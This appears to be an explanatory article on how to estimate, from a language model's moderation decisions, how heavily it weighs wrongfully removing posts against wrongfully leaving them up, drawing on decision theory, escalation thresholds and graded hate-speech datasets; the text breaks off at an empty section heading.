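# Inferring how a language model weighs wrongful removal against wrongful retention from its moderation decisions

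## How language models moderate content, and the two errors they can make

Content moderation means checking online posts against a platform's rules and deciding what to do about posts that break them. In the simplest case, the platform either removes a post or keeps it. Platforms long relied on human reviewers and fairly simple classifiers, and they now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for a growing share of this work.

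Any moderator will get some borderline posts wrong, either by removing a post that the rules allow or by leaving up one that they forbid. A habit of removing doubtful posts suggests that the moderator treats leaving up a violation as the worse mistake. Given some assumptions, an observer can use such habits to estimate the moderator's cost ratio, which is how many times worse it treats one mistake than the other.

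The question has some practical importance because language models already moderate content at scale. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was cutting back on contractors and testing tools built on language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says such models replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025. In Meta's tests, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. But *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that employees told the Guardian the systems often take down posts they should not. Both accounts could be true, because the overall error rate can fall while wrongful removals become more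 common.

### How a model arrives at a label

The most direct method is to give a general-purpose model the written policy and a post, and ask whether the post should be removed. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) did this in *Watch Your Language*, using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for 95 Reddit communities. Each prompt gave a community's description and rules, followed by a comment. The model had to answer yes or no on removal, list the rules broken, rate the severity of the violation from 1 to 5, and explain its answer.

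A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. This training narrows the range of harms such a model detects. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and the model missed about half of the harmful items when *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested it on a broader collection.

Some systems fall between these two. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model trained specifically for moderation that also takes the developer's policy as input when it classifies content. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and instead learns it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

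A developer can also send posts to a moderation endpoint, an online service that scores them. OpenAI's returns an overall flag. For each category, such as harassment, hate, self-harm or violence, it also returns a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the category applies. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibrating when it updates the underlying model.

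Inferring a model's own priorities from moderation decisions makes most sense when the model returns the final decision. If a general model returns only yes or no, the threshold for removing a doubtful post is inside the model, and both its training and the wording of the prompt affect it. If an endpoint returns a harassment score of 0.62, the developer chooses the cutoff, so any preference between wrongful removal and wrongful retention that shows up in the removals is at least partly the developer's.

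### Wrongful removal and wrongful retention

Setting the decision against the correct label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Post violates the policy | Post does not violate the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model removes it** | Correct removal | Wrongful removal (false positive), cost C_R |
| **Model keeps it** | Wrongful retention (false negative), cost C_K | Correct retention |

The cost ratio R is C_K divided by C_R. A ratio of 5 means the moderator weighs one wrongful retention the same as five wrongful removals, and a ratio below 1 means it treats wrongful removal as the worse error. The "correct label" in the table is usually the majority view of several human reviewers, who do not always agree.

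Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, does not distinguish between the two errors. For example, if 100 of 200 posts violate the policy, Model A might wrongly remove 25 permitted posts and wrongly keep 5 violating ones, while Model B wrongly removes 5 and wrongly keeps 25. Both models decide 170 posts correctly, an accuracy of 85%, but a user whose posts come close to breaking the rules would have a very different experience with each.

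Real models show the same pattern. Hu put seven existing safety benchmarks into one common format, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items, and ran a range of models on all of them. Four of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Benign items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
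| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini differ by less than one point in accuracy, but their proportions of wrongful removals and wrongful retentions are nearly reversed. The balance can also change when a developer updates a model. In the Reddit experiment, 86.9% of GPT-3.5's errors were wrongful retentions, judged against human moderators' decisions. Kumar and colleagues had run the same prompts and comments on a version released three months earlier. For the median community, the earlier version caught 63% of the comments that moderators had removed, and the later one caught 40%. When the later version did remove a comment, it was right 83% of the time, up from 75%.

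Error rates can reflect both how a model weighs the two errors and how well it recognizes violations, so these figures alone don't show that Llama-3.1-8B puts more weight on avoiding wrongful retention or that OLMo-2-7B puts more weight on avoiding wrongful removal. For example, OLMo-2-7B let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is plainly exclusionary but contains no slur. The model may have judged a violation likely and still let the statement stand, or it may have failed to recognize the hostility. Both would add the same error to its error rate. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how probable a violation was, or how probable the model took it to be.

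### Why both errors cannot be removed together

Suppose that ten posts each have a 40% chance of violating the policy, and the moderator has no way to tell which ones do. Removing all ten would produce about six wrongful removals, keeping all ten would produce about four wrongful retentions, and removing only some would produce a mix of the two. Without more information, the moderator can't eliminate both errors.

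How much this matters in practice depends on how many posts are like that. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It sampled 540,000 tweets, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries, from all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) during 24 hours in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Offensive tweets were abusive but did not target a protected group, and the policy allowed them.

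The team then ran automated detectors on these tweets, including Perspective API, a widely used commercial scoring service, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. GPT-5.1 received a definition of hate speech and had to answer 1 or 0 for each tweet. The team measured precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags. Wrongful removals lower precision, and wrongful retentions lower recall. No cutoff on the scores gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. GPT-5.1 had no cutoff to adjust, but its results were similar, with high recall only where precision was very low.

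Part of the reason is that detectors confuse hateful tweets with merely offensive ones. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were merely offensive. Detectors also misclassified tweets that quoted hate speech in order to discuss it. The problem is worse because hateful tweets are rare, making up only 0.29% of tweets on average across the languages, or 290 in every 100,000. A detector that caught all 290 and wrongly removed just 1% of the others would still take down about 1,000 permitted tweets, more than three for each hateful one. Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and benign posts, like Hu's, don't show this effect.

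Better evidence, such as a human reviewer's judgment, can reduce both errors at once, whereas moving a given detector's cutoff reduces one error only by increasing the other. The detectors classified tweets poorly but ranked them well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which human reviewers check the highest-ranked tweets. With the number of moderators that the platform reported, the system prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue. Better models should also help, but probably only up to a point, since the human annotators agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

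A platform's overall record may not show how it weighs the two errors, because a post that nobody reviewed stays up whatever the platform's priorities. In the same study, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after posting, and hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets. Scams had a removal rate 29 percentage points above that of neutral tweets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the persistence of hateful tweets to how Twitter allocated its resources, which does not necessarily mean that the company cared little about wrongful retention of hate speech. Labels from a language model are easier to interpret in this respect, because the model has at least processed every post that it labels.

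### What borderline posts reveal

The ten posts with a 40% chance of violation also show how an observer can learn about R from a moderator's decision. A moderator that tries to minimize the total harm from errors will remove the posts only if four wrongful retentions are at least as bad as six wrongful removals, that is, if R is at least 1.5. Keeping them implies that R is no higher than 1.5. If the posts were instead 99.9% certain to violate the policy, removal would be the better choice for any R above roughly 0.001, so nearly every conceivable moderator would remove them and an observer would learn almost nothing about R.

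Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved a general version of this point in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. One of their examples is the decision whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would impose quarantine, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how people weigh public health against individual freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people will decide differently depending on how they weigh the two. The weight the decision maker gives each error sets a threshold, the probability at which the decision switches, and an observer can locate that threshold from the decisions. The fewer cases there are near the threshold, the more decisions the observer needs to estimate it to a given precision, and if every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

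Laidlaw and Russell give two reasons for observing people's decisions instead of asking them which error they consider worse. Researchers often cannot question the people, who may also judge an abstract comparison differently from how they act in a real case. The first reason hardly applies to a language model, which an evaluator can query thousands of times. The second seems more serious. A question about values and a request to label a post are different prompts, and training may have shaped the responses to them separately, so a model could defend free expression when asked about it and still remove every doubtful post. Users are affected by the labels rather than by the model's stated values. Relying on labels requires an extra assumption, that the model's decisions follow violation probability closely enough for a threshold to exist.

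### From cervical screening to moderation

The method of inferring losses from decisions comes from medicine, where it is called inverse decision theory. Ordinary decision theory finds the best decision from the probabilities and losses of the possible outcomes. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, observed that doctors can often estimate the probabilities but struggle to specify the losses, which involve both patients' health and money. They instead started from the accepted procedure for diagnosing and treating precancerous cervical lesions, and calculated the range of losses for which it would be the best one available. An earlier conference poster from the group, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, presented the method as a way to bound relative costs.

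*Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) describes two uses for the result. Readers who accept that the procedure is optimal can use the calculation to learn about the losses, while those who doubt it can calculate the losses needed to justify the procedure and ask whether they are reasonable. The 2006 paper found evidence in favour of the standard of care. The 2007 paper, by the same five researchers, found that the standard of care was probably not optimal and that requiring a confirmatory biopsy after every positive Pap smear would be better. The two papers reached opposite conclusions on the same clinical question, which suggests that the conclusions may depend heavily on the probabilities and on the alternatives compared.

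An evaluator can assume that a language model applies a steady threshold when it labels posts, and infer from the labels how heavily it weighs wrongful removal against wrongful retention. Or the evaluator can leave open whether the model weighs anything, and ask what weighting would justify its labels and whether a sensible platform would endorse that weighting. The second approach assumes less about what goes on inside the model.

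No published study appears to have graded posts by violation probability, found the point where a model switches from keeping them to removing them, and inferred a cost ratio from that point. Existing work on moderation assumes the costs instead. Hu combines each model's two error rates with an assumed cost ratio and an assumed share of harmful content to find the moderator with the lowest cost. This is Qwen2.5-32B when the errors count equally, and OLMo-2-7B, despite its many misses, when no more than 5% of content is harmful. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when a model should pass a case to a human, also assumes the cost of a review relative to the cost of a misclassification, and varies that ratio from 0.4 to 0.9 to see how much the results change. Studies of medical decisions come closest to the full inference with language models.

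## How error costs set a removal threshold, and how the threshold gives back the cost ratio

Let p be the moderator's estimate of the probability that a post violates the policy, and assume for now that correct decisions have no cost. Removing the post is an error only if the post is permitted, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_R. Keeping it is an error only if it violates the policy, so keeping it has an expected cost of pC_K. Removal is worthwhile only if its expected cost is no higher than that of keeping the post. For a post with a 40% chance of violating the policy, this means that R = C_K/C_R must be at least 1.5.

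A moderator that minimizes expected cost removes the post when

(1 − p)C_R ≤ pC_K

Adding pC_R to both sides gives C_R ≤ p(C_R + C_K), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the removal threshold, t:

p ≥ t = C_R / (C_R + C_K)

Suppose C_R is 1 and C_K is 4, so t is 0.2. For a post with a 30% chance of violation, removal has an expected cost of 0.7 and keeping has an expected cost of 1.2. The moderator therefore removes the post, even though it is probably permitted. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

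The share of violating posts on the platform doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through p, since a doubtful post is more likely to be a violation where violations are common.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost. Departing from the rule adds more to the expected cost the further a post is from the threshold, because the expected cost of removing minus that of keeping equals (C_R + C_K)(t − p). With the costs above, keeping a post at p = 0.21 instead of removing it adds only 0.05, while keeping one at p = 0.6 adds 2. So a moderator can be somewhat erratic close to its threshold and still do nearly as well as possible.

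### From the threshold to the ratio

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by C_R gives t = 1/(1 + R). Solving for R gives

R = (1 − t) / t

| Removal threshold t | Cost ratio R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | One wrongful retention is as bad as nine wrongful removals |
| 0.2 | 4 | One wrongful retention is as bad as four wrongful removals |
| 0.5 | 1 | The two errors are equally bad |
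| 0.8 | 0.25 | One wrongful removal is as bad as four wrongful retentions |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | One wrongful removal is as bad as nine wrongful retentions |

Medical researchers routinely use this inversion. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. They suggest that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, which corresponds to ratios between 9 and 1.5. They think few men would wait for a 50% risk, since that would mean treating an unnecessary biopsy as equally harmful as a missed cancer. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, apply the same formula to language models that decide whether a patient needs emergency care. If a missed emergency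 is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds one in eleven.

Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, and so they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, as in the middle row of the table. A developer who trains a classifier this way has weighed the two errors equally, perhaps without meaning to.

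In the table, R also changes much faster at low thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 raises R from 1 to about 1.2, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises R from 9 to 19. An observer who can locate a threshold only to within a few percentage points will therefore know R quite well for a moderator near 0.5, but poorly for one that removes posts on very slight suspicion. Ordinary averages of R can mislead for a similar reason. Two moderators with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 lean equally far in opposite directions, yet their ratios average about 4.6. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives 1.

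### Why only a ratio can be recovered

Multiplying both costs by the same number leaves t unchanged. A moderator with costs of 1 for wrongful removal and 4 for wrongful retention has a threshold of 0.2, and so does one with costs of 100 and 400, so an observer can't distinguish them by their decisions. The ratio compares the two errors within one category and doesn't measure how serious that category is. If an observer finds a ratio of 4 for both spam and death threats, the moderator may still consider leaving up a threat worse than leaving up spam.

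Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. Removing a violating post may lead to an appeal that staff must handle, and it may also deter the next violation. This makes four costs, one for each combination of decision and correct answer. Laidlaw and Russell show that the four reduce to a single parameter. Correctly keeping a permitted post has some cost, possibly zero, and wrongly removing it adds only the difference between the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to violating posts. The total for perfect decisions depends on how many posts of each kind arrive, which the moderator cannot change, so it drops out when comparing one decision rule with another. Two net costs remain:

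- C_R is the cost of removing a permitted post minus the cost of keeping it.
- C_K is the cost of keeping a violating post minus the cost of removing it.

The threshold is C_R/(C_R + C_K), as before. Suppose a wrongful removal costs 1, a wrongful retention costs 3, and a correct removal brings a benefit of 1. The net C_K is 3 + 1 = 4, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If a second moderator instead assigned no benefit to correct removals and a cost of 4 to wrongful retentions, it would make the same decisions. We therefore cannot tell from a recovered ratio of 4 how much of the weight comes from the harm of a mistake and how much from the value of a correct decision.

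Both net costs must be positive, meaning that each error must cost more than the corresponding correct decision. Elkan calls this a "reasonableness" condition. If removing a permitted post cost no more than keeping it, while keeping a violating post still did harm, the best policy would be to remove everything.

Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. A well-known credit dataset assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever applied, so both refusals should have the same cost. A consistent table would assign no cost to any refusal and credit the bank with 1 for each repaid loan. The mistake doesn't change the bank's decisions. In both tables, wrongly refusing a loan costs 1 more than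 the correct decision and wrongly granting one costs 5 more, so the bank should refuse when the chance of default reaches one in six. The mistake matters only if someone adds up the costs to calculate how much money the bank has made.

### When the moderator can ask a human

Many moderation systems can also escalate a doubtful post to a human reviewer. Suppose every review costs C_E and the reviewer always decides correctly. Keeping a post has a lower expected cost than escalating it when pC_K is less than C_E, so the moderator keeps posts with p below C_E/C_K. Removing a post has a lower expected cost than escalating it when (1 − p)C_R is less than C_E, so the moderator removes posts with p above 1 − C_E/C_R. It escalates posts with p between these two thresholds.

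With C_R = 1, C_K = 4 and C_E = 0.4, the moderator keeps posts with p below 0.1, removes those with p above 0.6 and escalates the rest. Escalation replaces the single threshold of 0.2 with a band that lies mostly above it, because the expected cost of keeping a post falls by 0.04 for each percentage point that p drops, while the expected cost of removing it falls by only 0.01 for each point that p rises. Starting from 0.2, p has to rise by 40 points before removal has a lower expected cost than review, but fall by only 10 before keeping does.

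Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives these thresholds and the condition for escalation to be worthwhile. C_E must be less than C_R × C_K/(C_R + C_K), which is 0.8 in the example. This is the expected cost of deciding a post exactly at t, where that cost is highest. If both errors cost 1, the thresholds become C_E and 1 − C_E, so when a review costs 0.2, the machine decides only the posts below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this simpler version to a 1970 paper by Chow.

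Recovering R now takes both thresholds. If the moderator stops keeping posts at a and starts removing them at b, then R = (1 − b)/a, which is 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the example. An observer who overlooked the escalated posts and put the removal threshold of 0.6 into the ordinary formula would get 0.67 and wrongly conclude that the moderator weighs wrongful removal more heavily than wrongful retention. Using 0.1 instead would give 9.

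Even both thresholds are not enough to determine R if a review costs more for some posts than for others. This seems likely in practice, because a violating post may go on doing harm while it waits in the queue. Suppose a review costs 0.16 for a permitted post and 0.56 for a violating one, and C_K is 2 instead of 4. The thresholds are still exactly 0.1 and 0.6, although R has halved. Hu proves the general result. With escalation there are six costs, but the decisions depend on at most two numbers derived from them, so quite different sets of costs can produce identical behaviour. Without escalation, the decisions depend only on the ratio of the net costs. An evaluator who wants to know R should therefore make the model choose between removing and keeping, with no option to escalate. In this example, the moderator with C_K = 4 would then switch at 0.2 and the one with C_K = 2 at one third.

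Recent work on when moderation models should escalate posts to human reviewers mostly gives wrongful removal and wrongful retention the same cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* trains a second, simpler model to estimate the chance that a language model's label is correct, and escalates the post if this chance is too low. Its main experiments set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of a misclassification, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. With these costs, trusting the label is cheaper when its chance of being correct is above 0.36. But the paper's cost function charges the full cost of every error the system misses and also subtracts that cost for every error a reviewer catches. This counts the benefit of catching an error twice and raises the break-even point to 0.68. Elkan describes this kind of accounting mistake, but here it does affect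 decisions. The paper reports that its method cut costs by 71% for GPT-4o-mini compared with the best simpler method, but that figure depends on the same cost function.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study the thresholds that models use when nobody sets one. They asked eight language models to make a prediction and then either act on it or escalate. One task was to predict whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, so they could estimate the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time. Pooled across tasks, this accuracy ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for several other models. In their framework, a model should act only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. These figures imply that GPT-5-mini treated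 an error as about twice as costly as an escalation, and that some models treated it as more than ten times as costly. This ratio compares an error with an escalation, so it differs from R and can't show whether a model treats wrongful removal or wrongful retention as worse.

That difference matters when choosing between escalation methods. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tested two methods on posts that mix languages. One escalated posts when the model's confidence was low, and the other when its results differed between two versions of the same post. Escalating on low confidence produced fewer false flags on non-hateful posts (3.2% against 4.6%), but it let through more hate (1.6% against 0.3%) and sent more posts to reviewers (41.7% against 35.5%). A platform would have reason to prefer it only if it cared a lot about avoiding wrongful removal and could handle the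 extra reviews.

### What the formula assumes

This calculation assumes that the moderator minimizes expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people often don't, and point to prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give small probabilities too much weight. A moderator with a true ratio of 4 that treated a 10% chance as if it were 20% would start removing posts at 10%, and an observer would calculate a ratio of 9. Ignoring some of the available information, as a model might if it read a comment but not the thread around it, does less damage. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover the ratio by calculating p from only the information that the decision maker uses. If the observer doesn't know what that information is, recovering the ratio is sometimes still possible but may require many more decisions. If the observer knows only that the decisions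 are close to the best possible, no amount of data will identify the ratio exactly.

The formula also assumes that all errors of a given type within a category have the same cost. In Elkan's card payment example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. With these same values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. An observer who pooled the payments would find a threshold that depended on the mix of large and small ones. Moderation has the same problem, since leaving up a credible threat is worse than leaving up a mild insult, and more severe posts are often also clearer violations.

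Finally, the formula assumes that the policy gives a correct answer for each post, since p is the probability that the post breaks the rule. *LLM Performance Predictors* lets its models give two kinds of inconclusive answer, one for missing evidence and one for a policy that doesn't settle the case. Missing evidence fits the formula well, because more context would show whether the post breaks the rule. An unsettled policy fits badly, and a model's confidence may not show which posts are affected. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can be most confident about the posts that divide people most, which may include satire, reclaimed slurs or coded language. If half of reviewers think a reclaimed slur breaks the rule and half don't, a p of 0.5 describes their disagreement, and a model that removes the post may simply be applying the stricter half's reading of the policy.

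## Building a set of borderline posts graded by probability of violation

To find a model's removal threshold, an evaluator needs a graded borderline set, which is a collection of posts with known violation probabilities, many of them close to that threshold. Most moderation benchmarks can't serve as one because they give each post a single label. The benchmarks that do grade posts usually grade them by how harmful they are rather than how likely they are to be violations.

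### Probability of violation and severity of harm

A post's probability of breaking a rule is different from its severity. A routine insult may be almost certain to break a rule but do little damage, while an ambiguous remark that is probably innocent could be very serious if it is a real death threat. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for filters on its Gemini models, gives the example that "The robot punched me" might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. These filters block content by probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that give each category of harm separate scores for probability and severity.

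Inferring R requires the probability scale. If an evaluator orders posts by severity instead, the cost of wrongful retention rises with the grade, because leaving up a worse post does more damage. The violation probability usually rises too. Writing s for the severity grade and rearranging the earlier condition for removal, a moderator removes posts at grade s when

R(s) × p(s) / (1 − p(s)) ≥ 1

Suppose two moderators both start removing posts at the third of five grades. One estimates a one-in-three chance of violation there and weighs wrongful retention twice as heavily as wrongful removal. The other estimates a one-in-six chance and weighs wrongful retention five times as heavily. For both, the odds of violation times this ratio equal 1, so they switch at the same grade and an observer can't tell them apart from their decisions. Even an observer who knew each moderator's estimate would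 learn the ratio only for posts of that severity.

A cutoff on a severity scale can also express the policy itself. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,000 user prompts and chatbot responses in five severity tiers, from benign to extreme. Its strict policy treats only benign items as safe, while its loose policy also permits those of low and moderate severity. Moving this cutoff changes what counts as a violation, whereas moving a probability cutoff changes only how sure the moderator must be before acting. A platform with a very permissive policy could therefore still remove anything that might violate it.

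Ding and colleagues also tried using one scale in place of the other by converting the outputs of several guard models into a probability of "unsafe" and choosing the best cutoff for each policy. Qwen3Guard's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was still 19.2% lower for prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one. Part of this drop may occur because F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer, and half the benchmark's items violate the strict policy while only a quarter violate the loose one. But a drop would also be expected if a guard model's confidence mostly tracks whether an item is harmful at all.

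The solution is to hold severity roughly constant and vary the evidence. "I'm going to kill you tonight" is equally serious in any context if the author means it. The author almost certainly doesn't mean it in a comment on a friend's video game score, but may well mean it in a message to a former partner. A series of contexts between these two would change p while leaving C_K about the same.

### Turning votes into violation probabilities

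The evaluator still has to assign each post a probability of violation, p. One way is to recruit a reference panel of human judges who read the policy and vote on whether each post violates it. If 15 of 50 judges vote "violates", the evaluator sets p at 0.3.

The share of judges who vote that a post is a violation estimates the chance that a randomly drawn judge would consider it one, not the chance that a majority would. When 60% of a large pool of judges consider a post a violation, a single judge drawn from the pool has a 60% chance of voting that way, a panel of five has a 68% chance of doing so by majority, and a panel of 101 has a 98% chance. If the majority view of a large panel defines the correct label, very few posts are borderline, and this one is almost certainly a violation. An evaluator who uses vote shares as probabilities should therefore also define errors by the view of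 a randomly drawn judge, so that removing this post has a 40% chance of being wrongful.

Small panels give crude probabilities, since three votes can produce only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 20% of all judges would call a post a violation, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.2 with four votes, 0.06 with 50 and 0.03 with 200. Selecting posts by a small panel's votes is also risky, because many posts that split four judges evenly did so by chance, and the share of all judges who would call them violations is well away from 0.5. An evaluator who selects posts this way should get the final probabilities from a second panel.

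If the evaluator asks judges whether they would remove a post, their votes will partly reflect how they weigh wrongful removal against wrongful retention. A judge who thinks a violation is only 30% likely may still vote to remove. Asking whether the post violates the policy is better, but an unsure judge still has to choose yes or no. A rating scale with several points would lose less information.

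Judges should also vote without seeing a model's label. In Ding and colleagues' project, human annotators corrected labels proposed by a language model, which raised output from about 25 to 90 items per hour. That is a sensible way to label data quickly, but it could bias a reference panel's votes towards the judgments of the kind of system it is meant to test.

### When judges disagree about values

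Judges can split evenly on a post because they lack evidence or because they disagree about where hate speech begins. More context would resolve only the splits caused by missing evidence.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked in the HateXplain dataset for signs that people disagree about where hate speech begins. Three crowdworkers had labelled each of the dataset's 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the posts with disagreement divided workers only between "hateful" and "offensive". Workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, 58% had at least half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

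Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the workers probably read the posts the same way and applied different thresholds. This seems plausible, although two people can highlight the same slur and still disagree about a fact, such as whether the author was quoting someone. They also acknowledge that three votes per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise, since one careless worker can produce a 2–1 split.

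A detailed policy doesn't necessarily resolve such cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and preferred gemma4's citations in 51% of them, so neither model's reading was clearly better.

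When judges disagree because their values differ, p depends on the panel as much as on the post. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* notes that its measure of which posts are contested depends on who rated them and may not apply to other communities. The choice of panel can change R a lot. Suppose a model switches at posts that 20% of one panel and 50% of another consider violations. R is then 4 using the first panel's votes and 1 using the second's, even though the model's decisions are the same. An evaluator should therefore say who was on the panel, and could also recruit several panels and report a ratio for each.

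Measures of disagreement can help an evaluator find borderline posts, but they can't replace vote shares for ordering those posts by probability of violation. For yes-or-no votes, the spread of votes is the same whether 20% or 80% of judges object. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses the spread of human ratings to decide which comments most need review, and describes this as a proxy that doesn't directly identify ambiguity or a conflict of values.

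### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is probably the closest existing dataset to a graded borderline set. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and defined eight levels of content, from counterspeech and supportive speech up to calls for genocide. The corpus contains 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 annotators recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, attacking or defending a group, dehumanization, violence, genocide, and whether the comment was hate speech.

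Annotators differ in how readily they choose the more hateful answers. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a test from the strictness of its examiners. It predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the next milder one, such as "strongly agree" over "agree":

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

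Here p_nijk is the probability that rater j gives comment n answer k on item i. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the hatefulness of the comment. This is the score that the corpus reports.
- δ_i, the difficulty of the item. The genocide item has a high difficulty because few comments support genocide.
- α_j, the severity of the rater. Somewhat confusingly, a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful.
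- τ_k, the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below it.

For example, suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no item about the same comment, and the θ, δ and τ terms in the formula add up to zero. A rater with a severity of 0 then has a 50% chance of answering yes, one with a severity of 1 has a 27% chance, and one with a severity of −1 has a 73% chance.

The model can compare raters only if their work overlaps. Each annotator therefore rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a small reference set that the whole pool shared. Because the model accounts for strictness, it doesn't need raters to agree, which is fortunate. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, found only weak agreement on every item (below 0.5, where 1 is full agreement). (Researchers have since placed language models on the same scale as raters.)

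The score θ measures severity, so an evaluator can't use it directly as p. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* describes scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech and those between −1 and 0.5 as "neutral or ambiguous". That middle range can include comments that offend nobody and comments that divide raters. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5 as a cutoff to sort the comments into safe and unsafe, which discards the grading. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one of the dataset's creators placed a comment scoring 0.46 in the region of mild hate speech, but this cutoff labels it safe.

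An evaluator could instead reduce the hate speech item to two answers, use the fitted model to calculate the chance of a "yes", and average that chance over all raters' severities. This would give the probability that a comment violates a policy forbidding hate speech. The estimate would be steadier than a share of three or four votes because it draws on all ten items. However, the model gives each rater the same severity for every comment. A reclaimed slur may divide raters who otherwise apply similar standards, and the calculation would hide that disagreement. Sachdeva and colleagues also report that annotators were more likely to see hate speech in comments about groups they identified with, so a rater's severity does vary between comments.

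Raw vote shares from the corpus are less useful because most comments have few ratings. The public release has 135,556 ratings for 39,565 comments, or about 3.4 each, and the heavily rated reference comments raise that average. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used 2,974 of the comments, of which only 2,235 had at least two ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports more than 200 ratings for each of the 70 reference comments. But Kennedy and colleagues chose those comments as the best examples of each level, so probably few are borderline.

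### How many posts are enough

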